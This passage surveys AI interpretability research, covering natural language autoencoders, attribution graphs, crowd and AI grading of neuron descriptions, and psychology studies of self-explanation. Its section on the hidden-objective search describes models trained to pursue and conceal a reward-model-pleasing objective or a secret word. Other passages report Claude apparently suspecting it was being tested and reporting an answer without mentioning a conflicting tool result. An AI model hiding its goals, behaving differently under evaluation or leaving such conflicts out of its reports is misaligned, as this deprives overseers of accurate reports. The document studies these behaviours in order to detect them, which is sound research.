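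These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The error nodes, which can be large, remain unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues ran the largest replacement for a small test model without error nodes, on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the original graphs also don't show why the model moved information from one word to another, though a later version traces some of this. An experienced researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could very well miss a computation that matters for safety.

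### Natural language autoencoders

Both methods leave people with a large number of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the features with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z, at most about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If R(z) is its attempt, the loss is

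loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. After this step, the two networks together explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. In the main stage, the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from its original style, since the two networks could otherwise develop a code that people can't read. The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

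Anthropic used the method in 2026 while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early checkpoints (versions saved during training) sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, which had seemed an obvious trigger, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. In five conversations with replies in five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never any other foreign language.

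This pattern led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from slight hints and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

That is good evidence for a causal-history explanation, because the guess was specific and could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test the explanation more directly. Users could also have noticed the model switching languages, and someone who had worked with translated data might have guessed the cause. But only Anthropic could search the data, just as only OpenAI could look up the reward scores behind ChatGPT's goblins.

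NLAs also produce descriptions with invented details. One description of a short poem about a rabbit quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Another, of a passage on Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Anyone can check a quotation against the original text, but there is no comparable text for checking a claim about the model's reasoning.

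The researchers therefore also test descriptions by changing the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation between the two lines already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. This worked about half the time. Some of the new lines were strange, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

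The result shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. The failures may mean that the model stores part of its plan in other layers or at other words, or that the reconstruction was too rough. The successes are also open to question, because adding "mouse" to a description might simply make that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often.

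Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the loss measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it is true. A waiter who has to take a bill to "the woman drinking champagne" may find the right table even if she is drinking cider. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method. The descriptions from Chalnev's method could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to the activations, were better than the descriptions at sorting the same activations into categories.

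Šekrst and Geld also interpret the reward experiment more cautiously. It shows that some internal state affects Claude's choice, but this state need not be a belief about rewards. The same doubt applies to a finding in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). According to the NLA's descriptions, Claude suspected that it was taking a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure fell when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This would happen if the measure tracked suspicion, but also if it only tracked how artificial a prompt looked.

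The loss favours true statements to some extent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks claims one at a time in stories built from templates, where the researchers know exactly what each activation contains.

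Several groups have tried to improve the training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the reconstructor predict the range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of invented claims in three model families. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague.

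Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can improve an NLA's reconstructions while making it worse at naming the technique behind the answer to a maths problem. This is direct evidence that better reconstructions need not mean better explanations. Still, the descriptions can contain information that a model does not report when asked. The small model Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

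### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. They trained the model on made-up documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. The study supposedly showed that reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it did so. To succeed, investigators had to identify the objective behind this behaviour, which was to do whatever the model expected reward models to score highly.

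Four research teams took part without knowing about the training. Three had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The three successes prove that people with enough access can find such an objective. They are much weaker evidence of how far access explains the difference in results. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the outside team. The teams may also have differed in skill. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, their success does not show which they needed. One failure also can't establish that the task is impossible from outside, since a single team could easily fail even if half of all outside teams would succeed.

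Software agents can repeat the search many times with different tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the task on a newly trained version of the model. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA, but without the training data, found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a phrase like "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions.

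Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the habits. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on general text, which rarely if ever mentions the invented study. The NLA's training text did not include the study either, but the NLA started as a copy of the model, so it began with what the model had learned.

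Training data could be more useful than any of these tools if the agents searched the right part of it. Agents that had only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that also had data from the later stages did worse, because they expected the cause to be in that data and spent their time searching it.

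Agents succeed in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but attempts can be repeated. If 20 independent attempts each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. Most of the 20 reports would still be wrong, so someone would have to test the proposals on the model being studied. The attempts are also probably not independent, because the agents all run on the same underlying model.

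The hidden objective was also artificial, since researchers had put it there through narrow training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case, in which models were trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered one and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the word in most of the models. But most users who want an explanation of a chatbot's behaviour have no earlier version of the model to compare it with, and nobody knows in advance that there is a single secret to find.

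### Inside and outside methods compared

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on behaviour that nobody had planted. They first built an automated version of a user audit, in which an AI agent collects 30 replies to each prompt, picks out something unexpected and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code because a function's inputs were called "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

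The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also look inside the model up to five times, using a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

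The tools usually revealed both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

This is strong evidence against using these tools to predict the effects of edits, but it is a narrow test of their value. The predictor could look at activations but not change them, because changing the model or the prompt could have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore left out the interventions that provide the best evidence for attribution graphs. It also concerned explanations of behaviour, which outsiders can get more directly by editing the prompt and counting the replies.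 The NLA did help agents search for a hidden objective, where they needed to know what linked many different habits.

| Method | Check on faithfulness | Coverage | Cost | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled tests from outside | Repeat the test with one thing changed; cannot separate mechanisms with the same outputs | Inputs that people think to try | About $1–2 per automated investigation | Ability to send inputs |
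| Sparse autoencoder | Change a feature and see whether the output changes as predicted | Mostly common concepts, usually in one layer | Expensive to train, but much cheaper than an NLA to run | Weights |
| Attribution graph | Change features in the original model | One answer at a time; satisfying for about a quarter of prompts | Expensive to train, then one or two hours per graph | Weights |
| Natural language autoencoder | Edit the description and change the activation to match, or confirm the claim by another method | Whatever an activation contains and the verbalizer can put into words | About 500 tokens of text per activation | Weights |

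Using an NLA to describe every activation in a text of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of description, so researchers have to choose which parts to read. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. The main stage for Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors. Chatbot users examine far more conversations through ordinary use, but they see only the replies.

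Combining methods can make up for some of their weaknesses. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question. An outsider could have found the discrepancy by comparing the tool's output with the reply, but would not have known whether Claude had calculated the answer beforehand or checked the tool's result afterwards.

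People outside AI companies can check some of these findings. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a public website where anyone can use NLAs for two models with published weights, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Each user can request descriptions of up to 1,920 tokens an hour and download the code to train other NLAs. The site's developers have asked the public for better tests of when the descriptions are wrong. Many people could share this work, for instance by checking the descriptions for invented details about texts they know well. But they cannot repeat the Russian investigation, because Anthropic has not published the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 or the faulty training data.

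## People describing a model's parts and grading the descriptions

To describe a neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, people usually look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and ask what those inputs have in common. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, gives an example of a feature that responds most strongly to texts mentioning a round bowl, a tube with a circular cross section and the circular features on the Moon. Most people could suggest "words for round shapes" without knowing anything about AI.

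Such a description is easy to test because it predicts how the feature will respond to other texts. One test text in the example mentions the eleventh round of a competition. The feature should activate on that text if it responds to the word "round", but not if it responds to round shapes. Passing such tests would still not show how the feature affects the model's output.

### From labelled images to a public game

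In early work, people labelled the data and a program labelled the neurons. Network Dissection, published in 2017, used images in which people had marked which pixels belonged to a dog, a wheel and so on. The program found the areas where a neuron was strongly active and compared them with the labelled areas:

overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either

If the neuron's active area covers 40 pixels, the area labelled "dog" covers 50 and the two overlap by 30, the score is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. The program gives each neuron the label with the best score over all the images. People have to label the images only once, however many neurons there are. But the method can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

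MILAN, published in 2022, describes neurons without a fixed list of concepts. Online workers looked at the images that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote, in their own words, what those images had in common. The researchers used these descriptions to train a small network that could describe other neurons.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score a description, they had a model use it to guess how active the neuron was at each word in some texts. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the true activations. Human contractors' descriptions of some neurons scored higher than GPT-4's, but both scored poorly, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of only 0.16 for GPT-4's descriptions of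 400 of these neurons. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the contractors' higher scores don't show whether people would still do better.

That summer Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, used OpenAI's data and code to start Neuronpedia, a reference website for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It soon became a public game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players saw the texts that activated a neuron, then voted for an existing description or wrote their own, which a language model scored. Lin wrote in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that the aim was to use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately.

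Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. But players could see the existing descriptions first and probably wrote their own mostly when they thought they could do better, so this does not mean that the average player was as good as GPT-4 on the average neuron. Some players worried that seeing other people's answers would bias them. Others found neurons with two separate patterns that no single description seemed to fit. Scoring each description cost about $0.24, which Lin paid personally, so the site limited how many a player could submit per day.

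The game closed in early 2024. Lin's explanation is that it served only one part of one research question and that Neuronpedia could do more good by supporting many researchers with different interests, not that the players did badly. Neuronpedia became a research tool for searching features and changing them while a model runs. By March 2025 it held more than 60 million features and 50 million descriptions, about 5,000 times as many descriptions as the players had written. At one minute each, describing 60 million features would take a million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 500 people.

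AI models now write most of these descriptions, and some do more than read the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* presents an AI agent that follows the workflow of a human researcher on Neuronpedia. The agent gathers examples that activate the feature strongly and less strongly, forms a hypothesis and tests it, partly by changing the feature and looking at what the model then writes.

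### Naming what an image model relies on

People can also help to explain an image model without describing its neurons. In *What do You Mean?* (2021), Balayn, Soilis and colleagues at Delft University of Technology present a method that starts with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that most affect the model's answer. Online workers draw boxes around the things in the highlighted areas and name them, so a picture of an ambulance might produce "blue cross" and "orange stripe". Software corrects the spelling, merges words with similar meanings and builds a table with one row per image and a 1 or 0 for each name. A statistical test then identifies the names associated with particular answers from the model.

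The strength of the association is a number called Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model labels 150 images as ambulances and 150 as vans, and the workers find a flashing light in the highlighted areas of 90 ambulances and 9 vans. Let a and b be the numbers of ambulances with and without a light, and c and d the same numbers for vans:

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

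= |90 × 141 − 60 × 9| / √(150 × 150 × 99 × 201) ≈ 0.57

The workers only name what they see, which most people do well, and are not asked why the model gave its answer. The saliency maps and statistics connect the names to the model. Analysts can also test combinations, such as a cross with a flashing light, or stripes without a flashing light.

To check the method, the researchers planted a clue in photographs of pedestrians that a model had to sort by sex. They stamped a date on the photographs of one sex and a date and time on those of the other. The method gave "hour" and "minute" a V of 0.93, compared with 0.24 for "day". It also showed that a model trained to tell sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish) apart was using the background: water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters.

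The researchers named the parts themselves in these tests. When they gave the fish images to online workers, the workers' names also revealed the main background clues. But at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the names that the method found important matched the researchers' names, and the workers' names covered only 61% of the researchers' names. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the difference to vocabulary. For example, the researchers wrote "shellfish" where workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp". Workers were often more precise, and distinguished a shark's tail fin from its dorsal fin. The software that merged similar words also grouped lobster antennae with network infrastructure. A fixed list of names would avoid these problems but lose some of the detail that made the crowd useful.

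A larger weakness is that accurate naming cannot correct a bad saliency map. In one of the tests with planted clues, "coat" was significantly associated with the model's answers because coats were often next to the stamped text. Its V was only 0.19, and the researchers suggest treating anything below 0.2 with suspicion. But a background that appears in nearly every shark picture, such as water, could get a much higher V just by appearing alongside the shark. Developers could test whether the model relies on the water by replacing it in some of the pictures and seeing whether the answers change.

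### Why the strongest examples mislead

In most studies, raters judge a description of a neuron by looking at the images that activate the neuron most strongly and saying how well the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this ignores weaker activations, as well as images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 images out of 10,000, all of them showing lizards, and that the ten strongest happen to show green lizards. Raters who see only those ten should accept "lizard", "green lizard" and "animal" equally. Over all 10,000 images, the descriptions do very differently:

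| Description | Images that fit it | Of these, images that activate the neuron | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lizard | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Green lizard | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Animal | 4,000 | 100 | 0.12 |

"Green lizard" misses most of the images that activate the neuron, while "animal" fits thousands that don't. The correlation penalises both mistakes. Because the example treats the neuron as simply on or off, the formula for V gives the same numbers. Real activations vary in strength, so Oikarinen and colleagues use the general formula:

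correlation = average of [(activation − mean activation) / σ₁] × [(label − mean label) / σ₂]

The label is 1 if the image fits the description and 0 if it doesn't, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the activations and the labels. A computer can easily record the activations, but people have to supply the labels.

### Which images to show

In each of the study's online tasks, a worker looks at 15 images and selects those that contain, for example, a ground beetle. The worker earns $0.05 and the platform charges another $0.01, so one rating of one image costs $0.004. Getting three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in the test set would cost $600 per description. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to compare five ways of describing neurons on 200 neurons, and rating all 1,000 descriptions this way would have cost $600,000.

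A random sample of images is cheaper but often useless. If 1% of the images show a ground beetle, a sample of 90 has a 40% chance of containing none (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40), in which case nobody can calculate a correlation.

The researchers' solution is importance sampling, which means choosing informative images more often and correcting for this afterwards. Before anyone rates an image, SigLIP, an AI model that judges how well a text matches a picture, estimates whether the concept is present. Images are most informative when both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average, so those are the images that workers see most often. In the calculation, each image then counts in proportion to

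weight = chance of selection in a random sample ÷ actual chance of selection

An image with 20 times the usual chance of selection therefore counts one-twentieth as much. The estimate is right on average even if SigLIP is often wrong, but SigLIP's errors reduce the amount of work saved.

In the 2025 trial, importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. A better way of combining the ratings cut the cost by another factor of about five. Together, these changes reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. At that price, each description got two ratings for each of 90 images, which cost $0.72 per description at $0.004 per rating.

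### How much to trust a "yes"

The second saving comes from Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare a concept is. In a small trial, Oikarinen and colleagues found that a rater was wrong about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images show a ground beetle, two raters will both say yes to about 76 of them (100 × 0.87²). They will also both say yes to about 167 of the images without a beetle (9,900 × 0.13²), because there are so many more of these. So when two raters agree that an image shows a beetle, the probability that it does is only 76/(76 + 167), or 31%.

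For k raters who all say yes, with error rate e and a concept present in a share p of the images, the rule is

P(present) = p(1 − e)ᵏ / [p(1 − e)ᵏ + (1 − p)eᵏ]

If three raters all say yes, the probability rises to 75%. If two say yes and one says no, the no cancels one yes and the probability is 6%, the same as with a single yes, although a majority vote would count the beetle as present.

The jury theorem still holds here, but it is about accuracy across all images. A majority of three such raters labels about 95% of them correctly, mostly by correctly finding no beetle. Only about 17% of the images in which it finds a beetle actually have one. For a rare concept, most of the positive labels would be false alarms, so even a perfect description would get a low correlation.

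Bayes' rule in this form assumes that raters make independent mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the images without a ground beetle show some other insect that fools every rater. Then, if three raters say yes, the probability of a ground beetle is 23% instead of 75%. Such confusions seem likely, since workers spend about a second on each image and few of them are experts on beetles.

The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reports a higher error rate for the raters, about 23%, based on a larger trial with ten neurons instead of five. It also assumes that a concept is present in 5% of images instead of 1%. The probability that the concept is present is then 37% if two raters say it is, and 66% if three do. The researchers therefore collected more ratings, three for each of 180 images, which brought the cost of the study to $2,160. They estimate that the same accuracy would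 otherwise have cost about $90,000, so the saving was about 40-fold instead of 150-fold.

### What the raters found

None of the five methods described the neurons well. The best, Linear Explanations, got an average correlation of about 0.2, so its descriptions accounted for about 4% of the variation in activation. Allowing only one concept per neuron lowered the correlation, and the raters' mistakes probably did too. In a separate test that used SigLIP instead of people, combining several concepts in a description raised the score for one model from 0.24 to 0.38.

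Two methods that used large language models to write descriptions did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because the two methods focused on the images that activated a part most strongly, which made their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varied more. The raters may also have preferred simple descriptions to ones that required expert knowledge.

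The size of the winner's lead is uncertain because the same AI model, SigLIP, helped both to write the descriptions and to grade them. It supplied the labels from which the winning method chose its descriptions. The researchers also combined the human ratings with SigLIP's estimate for each image, which replaced the fixed share p. With 13% rater error, two yeses mean a 98% probability if SigLIP's estimate was 50%, but only 4% if it was 0.1%.

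In one of the two image models studied, Linear Explanations scored 0.245 with SigLIP's estimates and 0.102 without them. The runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.157 and 0.093. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the difference between the two methods was statistically significant only with SigLIP's estimates. Linear Explanations came first in both models with or without the estimates, so its first place is fairly secure, but the size of its lead depends heavily on them.

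### Replacing the raters with AI

The same study compared human ratings with SigLIP's estimates for ten neurons with fairly clear concepts. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, or as 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. The combination was the most accurate with between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone were more accurate above 1,000. A researcher who can afford only a few dozen ratings per description would therefore do better to use SigLIP alone, at least for concepts like these.

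SigLIP is a good grader on average, but for about a tenth of the neurons in one model, it was hardly better than chance at detecting the concept that best matched the neuron. People may be most useful for checking those neurons, if they know the concepts themselves.

For features in language models, the graders are usually other language models. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, which read a description and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. They then asked three people to describe 30 features and predict how each would respond to the 15 texts, for a total of 450 predictions per person. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time on average.

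This is strong evidence that an AI model can stand in for annotators like these on features like these, but weaker evidence about individual features. A feature's score is its share of correct predictions, and the correlation between the human and AI scores was only 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators. Both results can be true because most features score very highly, with an average of about 92%. One changed prediction out of 15 moves a feature's score by almost 7 percentage points, which can be enough to move it past many others. The AI grader is therefore more reliable for an average over many features than for identifying the badly described ones.

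The match rate also doesn't measure whether the predictions were right. If the people and GPT-5-mini both wrongly expected a feature to respond to the same text, this still counted as a match. Jin and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini with a larger model, GPT-5, and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. Two models from the same company may well share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

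### A rule that never reads the description

A test can be meaningless even if its grader always agrees with people. Chen studied a common test called fuzzing, in which the grader sees a description of a feature and a short text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. The feature gets a high score if the grader answers yes for texts that activate it and no for texts that don't.

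The problem is in how the software chooses which words to mark. In a text that activates the feature, it marks only the words where the activation is at least 30% of its maximum. In the other texts, it marks random words, as many as are active, even weakly, in an average activating text. Suppose a feature is active on four words in a typical activating text but reaches the 30% threshold on only two. The software then marks two words in the texts that activate the feature and four in those that don't, so anyone who knows this can pass the test by counting the marked words.

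Chen tried this trick on 1,001 sets of test results stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on other texts, so always answering yes scores 0.5. A rule that only counted marks scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the AI graders, which had read the descriptions.

The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks in the non-activating texts. A similar rule without this information scored 0.905. On another 500 features, it scored 0.902 and the AI graders scored 0.844. On 27 sets of results for a newer model, Gemma, the difference was too uncertain to show whether the rule or the graders did better. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them using a version of its software. The reconstruction reproduced the order of the texts in every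 stored set, which suggests that it is accurate.

A high score on this test is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a good description. But the result does not show that the AI graders were counting marks. Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of text had the same pattern of marks, and the counting rule then did no better than chance. Chen could rerun only one of the original graders, a Llama model, and its score hardly changed. Chen also rescored two sparse autoencoders that earlier researchers had compared, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Published rankings may therefore be right, even though the scores behind them are weaker evidence of good descriptions than they seem.

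The two studies are compatible. Jin and colleagues examined whether an AI grader behaves like a person, while Chen examined whether the fuzzing test separates good descriptions from bad ones. Jin and colleagues' test also has no marked words, so nobody could pass it by counting marks. Replacing the AI graders with a crowd would not fix the fuzzing test, because people could count the marks too.

A simple control is to give the grader the description of a different feature. If the score stays high, it cannot be due to the description. Chen did this with a commercial model called Jev, which predicted a feature's activation at each word in freshly chosen texts. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 on average with the right description and 0.01 with the wrong one, so Jev was clearly using the description. The same control would work for human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues'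 design is already less prone to high scores that don't depend on the description, because workers only say whether a concept is in the picture, and a computer then compares their answers with the neuron's activations.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that these scores mix together the quality of the description, the grader's skill and whether the feature has a clear meaning at all. Leaving out the description is one way to test only whether the meaning is clear. A person sees the images that activate a neuron most and least, then decides which of two new images belongs with the first group. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaced the person with a program that measures how similar images are, and its results correlated highly with people's. Both versions can show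 that a neuron's images have something in common, but someone still has to describe what they share.

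## Why human explanations of a model can convince and still be wrong

Researchers can check a description of a neuron against the neuron's activations. People explain most other things, including their own choices, without such a check. Psychologists have found that a wrong explanation often sounds as good as a right one, even to the person giving it.

### How people explain themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

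Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a decision by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by recalling how they reached it. They can therefore miss a real influence or report one that had no effect. In one experiment, people watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them.

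These studies don't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of what would affect people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process, and that introspection should reveal only the process. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers right about why they preferred one pair.

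*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* gives more direct evidence that people do know something about their own choices. Participants chose between homes to rent, or between films, each with a list of attributes. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared the estimates with what the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. When other people saw the same choices and judged the weights, with a bonus for accuracy, their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

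The results are compatible with the stockings survey. A home's attributes were on the screen and obviously relevant, whereas hardly anyone would think of a position on a table as a reason for liking stockings. The observers matter most for explaining AI, because someone who explains a model's decision is always an observer and has no private knowledge of it.

### Reasons for choices people never made

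Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. The researchers called this choice blindness.

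Some of the reasons could only apply to the face the participant had not chosen. One participant who had picked a blonde woman claimed to have made the choice because of the woman's dark hair. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, such as praise for the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Raters who did not know which faces the experimenter had switched found the reasons for the switched faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell which explanations were about a real choice.

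The share of switches that people notice varies between experiments. When Hall et al. (2010) switched jams and teas in *Magic at the Marketplace*, people noticed no more than a third of the switches. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singapore study that used faces, they noticed 16.9% at the time. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, they noticed 40.5% of 264 switches.

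People may also notice a switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer, without a card trick, and measured participants' pupils, which dilate with surprise. The pupils dilated more after a switch, whether or not the person reported it. In a memory test afterwards, participants also identified switches they had not mentioned. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews with the original participants ruled out that they had been afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi and colleagues' evidence is better than an interview, but they have little evidence about switches that people neither reported nor remembered, because only 11 participants in the first experiment provided such data. Pupils might also react to something the person has not consciously noticed.

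Nobody disputes that the participants gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made. The dispute is about whether they did not notice this or noticed and went along out of politeness.

People also overestimate how well they can explain everyday objects. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of each, and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it to be much stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things, so the attempt seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in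 general. People who use a chatbot every day may likewise feel that they know how it works until they try to explain it step by step.

### Giving a machine a player's reasons

If people's reasons are convincing, developers can use them to make a machine seem easier to understand. In studies published in 2018 and 2019, Upol Ehsan and colleagues had people play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and say why they made each move. The researchers used the recordings to train a network to translate a game situation and a move into an English sentence. A separate program then played the game, and the network supplied a reason for each of the program's moves. Readers rated these reasons well above randomly chosen ones.

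In a later paper, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, describe the technique as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior" and put their thoughts into words. They used it for a robot that has to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robot learned by a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table with a number for every possible action in every situation. The number estimates how much reward will follow, and the robot always takes the action with the highest number. During training, each experience adjusts one entry:

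new value = old value + step size × (reward + discount × best value in the next situation − old value)

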